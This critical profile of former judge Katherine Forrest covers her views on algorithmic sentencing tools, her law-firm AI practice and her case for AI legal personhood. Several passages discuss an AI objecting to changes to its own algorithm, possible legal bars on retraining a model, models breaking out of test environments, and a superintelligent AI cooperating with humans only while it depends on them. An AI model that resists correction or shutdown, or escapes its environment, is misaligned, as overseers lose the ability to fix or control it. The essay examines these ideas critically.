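In the book, published in 2021, Forrest took a firmer position and started from a theory of justice instead of the software. Utilitarianism is the view that the right policy is the one with the best total result. Forrest argues that risk assessment tools are utilitarian because designers tune them to be right about as many people as possible. The most common patterns in the data then count most, and the errors harm people who do not fit those patterns. She still held this view in 2024, when she told Benjamin that AI "by its nature, reduces to a utilitarian theory of justice".

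That premise goes too far, because a prediction doesn't determine what a court should do with it. A court could use the same score to lengthen a prison term or to offer drug treatment. The premise works better as a claim about how judges use the tools, since a judge who adds two years to a sentence because of a high score imprisons one person longer for everyone else's safety.

Forrest contrasts utilitarianism with the Constitution and the Declaration of Independence, which she reads as protecting each person individually. She draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. Rawls thought they would insist on basic liberties that nobody could trade away for a larger total benefit. On this view, a defendant deserves a decision based on his own case, not on the average person with a similar record.

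But judges generalise too. Federal law requires them to consider whether the public needs protection from a defendant's future crimes, and most have guessed at this from age and criminal record. Forrest did the same. She writes that her sentences rested partly on her "personal assessment" of how likely each person was to reoffend, and that she still does not know whether those assessments were accurate.

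Her next premise is the factual claim that the tools are often wrong, that they treat black and white defendants differently, and that their makers hide how they work. Rakoff reviewed the evidence for The New York Review of Books and put the error rate at 30% to 40%. He explained that of every ten people predicted to reoffend, three or four will not. COMPAS's own published studies show error rates of 29% to 37% for violent crime and 27% to 31% for other crime.

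Rakoff's explanation is reliable only where reoffending is common. Suppose that 10 out of 100 defendants will commit a violent crime, and a tool marks 35 people as high risk, including 7 of those 10. It wrongly marks 28 people and misses 3, so its error rate is 31%. But 28 of the 35 people it marked, or four in five, will not commit a violent crime. For rare crimes, an error rate of about a third can therefore understate Forrest's point.

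On race, Forrest writes that the tools are "materially worse" at predicting crime by black defendants than by white ones, and that there is "no longer any real debate" that results differ. The second statement is easier to defend than the first. An analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly mark black defendants as high risk, and white defendants as low risk. But a given score meant much the same thing for both groups. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at Virginia, explained on the panel that a tool generally cannot be fair in both senses. Some invented numbers show why:

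| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Marked low risk | 40 | 80 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 12 (30%) | 24 (30%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 52 | 64 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly marked high risk | 24 (46%) | 8 (12.5%) |

A high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is almost four times as likely to get a high score as someone in the other group who will not, because more people in group A reoffend. Hellman thinks the last row is closer to what fairness means, since it concerns how the tool treats people and not just what a judge should believe about them. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* warns against relying on that measure. If police arrested another 48 people from group A who were low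 risk and never reoffended, the 46% would fall to 24% and the tool would look fairer, though nobody would be better off.

Forrest's factual case is strongest on secrecy. She points out that the long COMPAS user guide does not disclose the algorithm, the precise inputs, the weights or the data. Rakoff adds that a trial court would probably not admit such a score as expert evidence because nobody outside the company can test the method, though no such rule applies at sentencing.

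Forrest concludes from these premises that the tools, in their present form, are unfit for decisions about liberty. She accepts, however, that good AI could in theory help a judge whom the law requires to predict crime. This is hard to reconcile with her opening argument, because if it is unfair to sentence people by what similar people tend to do, a more accurate tool would also be unfair. The earlier article did not have this problem, because better design might fix every fault it described. Forrest has since kept both positions. She told Benjamin that the right data could make judges more consistent, but that a human must decide guilt and punishment for a long time to come.

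The book's other example is lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving each strike. A weapon that is accurate on average can still kill the wrong person, who gets no hearing or appeal. But the law of war weakens the comparison, because it lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers without any finding about what each has done. The right to an individual decision that Forrest finds in the Constitution has no close equivalent there.

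### Reviews and evidence

Rakoff called the book "short but incisive" and agreed with its conclusion. He dismissed the limit *Loomis* put on using scores as "camouflage", since a judge who hears that a scientific instrument has found a defendant dangerous will naturally give that weight. He also went further than Forrest: he thinks it is unfair to lengthen anyone's sentence for crimes they have not committed, whoever makes the prediction, and he worries that better tools would encourage judges to do it more. His position avoids the tension in Forrest's argument, but it rejects a factor that Congress has told federal judges to consider since 1984.

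Henderson (2022), in *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner (Book Review)*, shared Forrest's dislike of secrecy but thought she had compared the tools with an ideal, when courts must choose between a tool and actual judges, who have their own biases and whose reasoning is also hidden. Chohlas-Wood told the panel that in one jurisdiction his group studied, one judge detained half of defendants and another released 90%, even after adjusting for differences between the cases. Henderson also objected that Forrest used "artificial intelligence" for almost any formula a computer runs, and that autonomous weapons were a distraction from questions such as whether an arrested person will turn up for trial. He seems right on all three points, though the first does not answer her complaint that a defendant cannot challenge a secret score.

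Conklin and Wu (2021), in *Justice by Algorithm*, thought the book did an excellent job on fairness and race. Their review also discussed how the tools compare with human judges, what an "error rate" measures, and how often people misunderstand recidivism. Eaglin told the panel that most tools predict whether a person will be arrested again within two or three years. A person can be arrested without having committed a crime, or commit one without being arrested, so even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would not perfectly predict crime.

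The evidence does not support a single verdict on all such tools, because they vary by state, many are closed to outside researchers, and they change so quickly that findings can be out of date in a few years. COMPAS is one of the better studied. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth, found that people recruited online predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. The researchers also matched its accuracy with a formula that used only age and criminal record, while COMPAS may use up to 137 facts. A court could therefore publish such a formula and lose little or no accuracy. This would answer Forrest's objection to secrecy but not her objection about race, because criminal records still depend partly on whom the police chose to arrest.

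## Paul Weiss, the AI practice and the case for AI legal rights, since 2023

Forrest left Cravath for Paul Weiss in January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The firm said on 17 January that she would work on investigations, trials and the defence of companies facing regulators or prosecutors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paul Weiss Drafts Ex-Federal Judge, DOJ Antitrust Official in NY* (2023). In the announcement on its website, the firm praised her knowledge of law and technology but mentioned AI only when listing her books and lectures. The clients it named had hired her for other work. They included a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary in an antitrust suit and the Boston Red Sox baseball team in an investigation into stealing opponents' signs.

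Forrest explained the move that April to Leaders. Her practice covered antitrust, intellectual property, investigations, AI and cryptocurrency, and she thought Paul Weiss was strong in all of them. She also saw the firm as a place to build an AI practice and publish on the subject, and said it had already introduced her to clients. She later told The Wesleyan Argus that the firm had offered to let her hire the people she wanted.

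Her titles changed as that practice grew. She was co-chair of the Digital Technology Group when Benjamin interviewed her in January 2024, and its chair by April, according to Paul Weiss's *Katherine Forrest Explores Legal and Ethical Challenges of AI Personhood* (2024). By October 2025 she chaired the Artificial Intelligence Group, according to Paul Weiss's *Judges Have Always Adapted to New Technologies, Katherine Forrest Tells Politico* (2025). In June 2026 the International Bar Association's *Lawyering in the age of AI* introduced her as co-chair of the Global Artificial Intelligence Group and vice chair of the firm.

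In March 2025 President Trump withdrew an executive order against Paul Weiss after the firm agreed to do $40 million of free legal work for causes his administration supported. Brad Karp, who had welcomed Forrest as the firm's chairman, stepped down from that post in February 2026. The firm's biography of Forrest does not connect her with either event.

The AI group represents clients in lawsuits and advises them on coming regulation, limiting legal exposure and good practice. The biography names none of its clients, but Forrest's columns in the *New York Law Journal* give some idea of the questions they face. In April 2026 she wrote about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. Anthropic said the model had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Paul Weiss's *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (2026), Forrest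 warned lawyers that other developers, including some abroad, might already have similar models. Two months later, according to Paul Weiss's *When Models Are So Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026), she wrote that new federal directives still did not form a coherent framework, which left developers unsure what they could release.

She also told The Wesleyan Argus that AI already does some of the associates' early research far better than they do. She expects the pyramid of partners and associates at firms like her own to become "more of a rectangular box" with fewer lawyers in it.

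### Courts, teaching and the podcast

Forrest has trained judges on AI for the National Judicial College and in a UNESCO programme, and has given keynote speeches to New York's state judges. She co-chairs the New Jersey courts' AI initiative and sits on the American Bar Association's task force on law and AI. By 2026 she had taught for ten years at New York University's law school, where she and a colleague give a course on quantitative methods.

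Forrest and her co-host, Scott Caravello, explain technical subjects to lawyers on the podcast *Waking Up With AI*, which had passed 100 episodes by mid-2026. In January 2026, for example, they discussed an OpenAI proposal to detect dishonest answers by having models write "confessions", according to Paul Weiss's episode list.

Her advice to the courts is more hopeful than her book on risk assessment tools might suggest. As a judge, she had seen people without lawyers file claims that deserved to win but that they did not know how to pursue. She told Benjamin that a good enough AI could turn their own accounts into proper complaints, which would also make the judge's work easier.

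### From judging people to the status of AI

In 2023 Forrest and Jerrold Wexler published *Is Justice Real When "Reality" Is Not?*, on how ideas of justice should change in virtual worlds, the online spaces where people meet and trade through avatars. Like her 2021 book on whether software should help judge people, it was about justice for humans.

That November, Forrest gave a talk at Fordham University's law school about what humans might owe to AI, published as *Of Another Mind* (Forrest, 2024). She said that she did not believe AI was sentient but thought sentience was "just a matter of time". She expected any such mind to be so unlike a human one that it would be futile to wait for AI to think like people.

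Most of her evidence was about what AI could already do, including passing the bar exam, but she also described two strange conversations. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and said he believed it was a person. Google investigated and rejected his claim. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, spent two hours talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and told him it loved him. Forrest was most disturbed by LaMDA's remark that it could not grieve for the dead. She thought this could show that the model knew it differed from the people around it.

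A program trained on vast amounts of human writing, including fiction about lonely machines, could produce the same sentence without knowing anything about itself. Forrest admitted in the talk that she had "no idea what to make of" Lemoine's story. Five months later she wrote that the two conversations alone showed that AI had passed the Turing test. They could not show that, because the questioner in Turing's test must work out which of two hidden speakers is the machine, and Lemoine and Roose both knew they were talking to one. Later models have passed controlled versions of the test, which is evidence that they can converse convincingly but not that they feel anything.

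### The argument for legal personhood

Forrest made her fullest case for AI legal rights in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024), published in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum in April 2024. The paper starts with the history of legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. In 1857 the Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott* that people of African descent could not be American citizens. Married women in New York could not control their own property until 1848, and the Constitution did not protect women's right to vote until 1920. The law changed in each case, although the people it had excluded had not become more intelligent. The law also treats a human being with no cognitive ability as a person. Forrest concludes that American law has never made personhood depend on intelligence.

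She then turns to corporations, which exist only in law but can own property, sign contracts and sue. The Supreme Court has held that they have a right against unreasonable searches, a right to spend money on political speech and, in a 2014 case about a family-owned company, a right to religious exercise. New Zealand has made a river a legal person. The law can therefore give rights to an entity that does not resemble a human, if people find that useful.

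Forrest defines sentience in AI as a combination of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, self-awareness, and an awareness of one's place in the wider world. She argues that harm to an AI with these traits might matter in itself, and that the AI would need some way to seek redress. Unlike a corporation, whose rights protect the people behind it, an aware AI might need protection from its owners. Forrest accepts that nobody may ever know for certain whether an AI is sentient, and writes that in that case "the ethical tie" should go to the AI.

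The history supports less of this argument than it seems to. It shows that courts and legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, which few lawyers would dispute, but it doesn't help establish whether a machine has interests of its own. Enslaved people and married women always had feelings and interests, which courts and legislatures chose to ignore, while corporations received rights for human convenience.

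Her argument therefore depends heavily on her definition of sentience, which is unusual. Many philosophers use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, especially pleasure and pain, because a being that feels can be badly off. An AI could solve new problems and describe its own situation accurately while feeling nothing. Forrest knows the usual meaning and sets it aside as too human. She suggests that an aware AI might notice changes in its treatment in a way that has "an emotive quality", but does not explain why awareness would produce this quality.

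### How the lawsuits might go

Much of the essay is about what judges should do, and Forrest is more convincing here. She expects the first cases to concern harm that AI does to people. When a company's hiring software discriminates or a badly programmed machine damages an assembly line, courts can trace the fault to whoever designed or used the system. Tracing fault is harder when a model drifts from its original purpose, or does something that nobody who built, sold or used it wanted. The hardest case is the "distributed" AI of her 2018 lecture, which might spread like a virus and post lies about people. Forrest suggests that compulsory insurance might pay the victims if nobody could find its source, though she worries that this would encourage recklessness.

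She would hold humans responsible even if the AI were sentient and meant to do the harm, at least when such cases first arise. Developers already know that AI may act on its own, so they can foresee the harm. This answers a common worry about AI personhood, that companies would use it to shift blame onto their products. But Forrest writes that the wish to shield people from liability might one day lead politicians or courts to grant AI legal status, as it did with corporations.

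Lawsuits to protect AI would come later. Since an AI could not sue, a court might appoint a guardian to act for it, as courts do for children. The guardian could ask a trial judge for an order recognising the AI's status, relying on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Forrest thinks the trial judge's decision would carry unusual weight, because the technology might be obsolete before the case reached the Supreme Court.

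This part has several weaknesses. The clause restrains state governments, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a victory under it might not stop an owner from deleting one. Forrest also relies on *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, because she thinks it separated important rights from any test of mental development. But the majority expressly declined to say whether or when a fetus has rights. She also cites *Thaler v. Vidal* as a ruling that an AI cannot be the author of a picture, but that case was about whether an AI can be the inventor on a patent. A different case reached a similar result on copyright.

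### Rights and safety

Forrest has never proposed giving AI every right that humans have. At Fordham she warned that if an AI had the full Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches and seizures, changing its algorithm might count as seizing it. She thought an emergency might justify a change without a warrant, but had no answer for the case where people simply wanted the AI to behave differently and it objected. She told Benjamin that the same right, combined with a right to due process, could cause trouble if safety problems emerged.

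She also worried about free speech, because an AI more persuasive than any human could spread conspiracy theories worldwide, and in many cases nobody could sue to stop it.

The Fourth Amendment, her example, binds only the government. It could delay officials who wanted to seize or shut down a dangerous model, but a company could go on retraining its own unless Congress or a state passed a law against altering an AI without its consent. Such a law would be a much greater obstacle to safety, because engineers correct a model's faults by retraining it, often before they know how serious the faults are. Forrest's rule that ties go to the AI would therefore hinder safety work very little if it only forbade cruelty, but a great deal if it covered retraining. She does not say which protections it should cover.

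*AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, distinguishes "singularist" theories, which treat personhood as one status, from "clustered" theories, which treat it as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Forrest's proposal makes most sense under a clustered theory, because a legislature could then, for example, ban the gratuitous mistreatment of an AI without giving it free speech or a veto over its own retraining.

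### Objections and replies

Some critics would keep rights for humans. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, accepts that corporate rights give supporters of AI personhood an arguable case. But he points out that Americans historically reserved rights such as free speech for humans because of beliefs about how humans were created. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI (*Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*).

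Forrest replies that the old tradition also excluded most humans, and that people were confident about their superiority to animals until scientists found that at least some animals are conscious. Her reply is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it does not refute a rule limited to humans, because the exclusion of some humans can be corrected by including all of them. Forrest has the opponents make almost the same argument in an imaginary court hearing at the end of her Yale essay. They tell the judge that the law of personhood was at times entirely wrong but at least concerned human beings. She leaves the case undecided.

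Other critics doubt that AI acts for itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the autonomy of robots might call for a new legal status. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, calls that autonomy "dubious". Forrest points to abilities that language models develop without being taught. But a system can do something its engineers didn't predict without having chosen to do it.

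The hardest objection for Forrest is about whether AI can feel. Sceptics have long said that a language model only predicts the next word, and so has no inner life however well it writes. Forrest answers that prediction is merely AI's "origin story" and that models now handle context, character and plot. That is a good reply to people who think AI cannot reason, but it does not answer those who accept that AI reasons well and still doubt that it feels. Forrest calls people who refuse to recognise AI's awareness "sentience deniers", which is odd because she denied in the same talk that AI was yet sentient.

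Some people favour AI personhood for reasons other than ethics. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, imagines a self-aware AI serving as a company director, and thinks this desirable only if the AI creates more value as a director than as a tool. By this test, an AI that suffered but managed badly would have no claim to the job, but Forrest would still ask what people owed it.

### *Of Another Mind*

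Forrest reused the title of her Fordham talk for a book with Amy C. Zimmerman. In January 2024 the book was due that May with the subtitle "The Ethics of Cognitively Advanced AI", but by April the subtitle had become "Cognitive and Aware Artificial Intelligence". The Singapore publisher World Scientific brought out the 340-page book in 2026, with its subject changed to "Navigating a New Social Contract with Superintelligent AI". One bookseller's listing gives the publication date as 24 May and another gives 25 June, but Forrest confirmed in Paul Weiss's *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence* on 31 July that the book was on sale.

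She had explained the change on Paul Weiss's podcast in September 2025, when the book was nearly finished. She had begun by asking whether humans should give rights to a conscious AI, but had come to think this "might not be the right question" because it assumes that humans will decide. A superintelligent AI, one whose abilities exceed those of humans across most tasks, might not need humans to give it rights. She put the new question to The Wesleyan Argus as "What rights are we going to have?"

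A social contract is the set of rules that people accept to live together. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whom Forrest mentions, thought people would accept such rules because life without them would be violent and short. Forrest observes that humans never felt obliged to include animals, which could not threaten them, and that a superintelligent AI might see humans the same way. It might cooperate only while it needed humans to act for it in the physical world.

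This is a serious problem for any contract with AI. Hobbes thought people had reason to agree because they were roughly equal, so that even the weakest could kill the strongest. David Hume later wrote that if humans lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make their resentment felt, they would owe those creatures kindness but not justice. In Forrest's scenario, humans are the weak creatures. They would have to secure their terms while AI still depended on them, and in a form that a stronger AI would continue to respect.

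According to the publisher's description, Forrest and Zimmerman argue in *Of Another Mind* (2026) that AI could become superintelligent without being conscious, but that consciousness might be useful in a contract built on mutual respect. Humans are conscious and still left animals out of such a contract, which counts against the second claim. Separating intelligence from consciousness also weakens Forrest's 2024 essay, which treated growing cognitive ability as a reason not to rule out sentience.

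Forrest said on the podcast that if an AI became conscious without becoming superintelligent, humans would still have to choose whether to give it rights. Near the end of the Yale essay, she had already warned that if humans treated a thinking AI as property and it later became more powerful than they were, they might find themselves "on the receiving end of the same logic".

By July 2026 she was speaking mainly about control. After several AI models had broken out of their test environments, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to be able to shut their models down. Forrest doubted that a kill switch would work well, because there are so many models and separate sources of power. She wanted developers to build in "situational awareness", so that a model would recognise when it was somewhere it should not be and stop. In 2024 she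 had said that this kind of awareness might help give an AI a claim to protection. If she was right, developers who follow her safety advice will also raise the ethical question of whether their models deserve protection.

### Her commercial interest

Forrest earns part of her living by advising companies about AI, and her books, columns and podcast help make her known to them. A lawyer in that position benefits when companies believe that AI is changing fast and that the law is unprepared. This is a reason to look for other evidence before accepting her claims about AI's progress, such as her remark in July 2026 that "a kind of proto-superintelligence" already exists.

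Her views on rights are harder to explain as salesmanship. Companies that own AI would lose some control over it if courts protected it, and they would gain nothing from her view that humans should pay for the harm even a sentient AI does. At Fordham she warned that owners have a financial reason not to reveal signs of awareness in their models. Companies might welcome AI personhood if it moved liability from them to the machine, but Forrest's proposal would not do that in the early cases. Paul Weiss does not name the AI group's clients, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them has a stake in a particular argument she makes.
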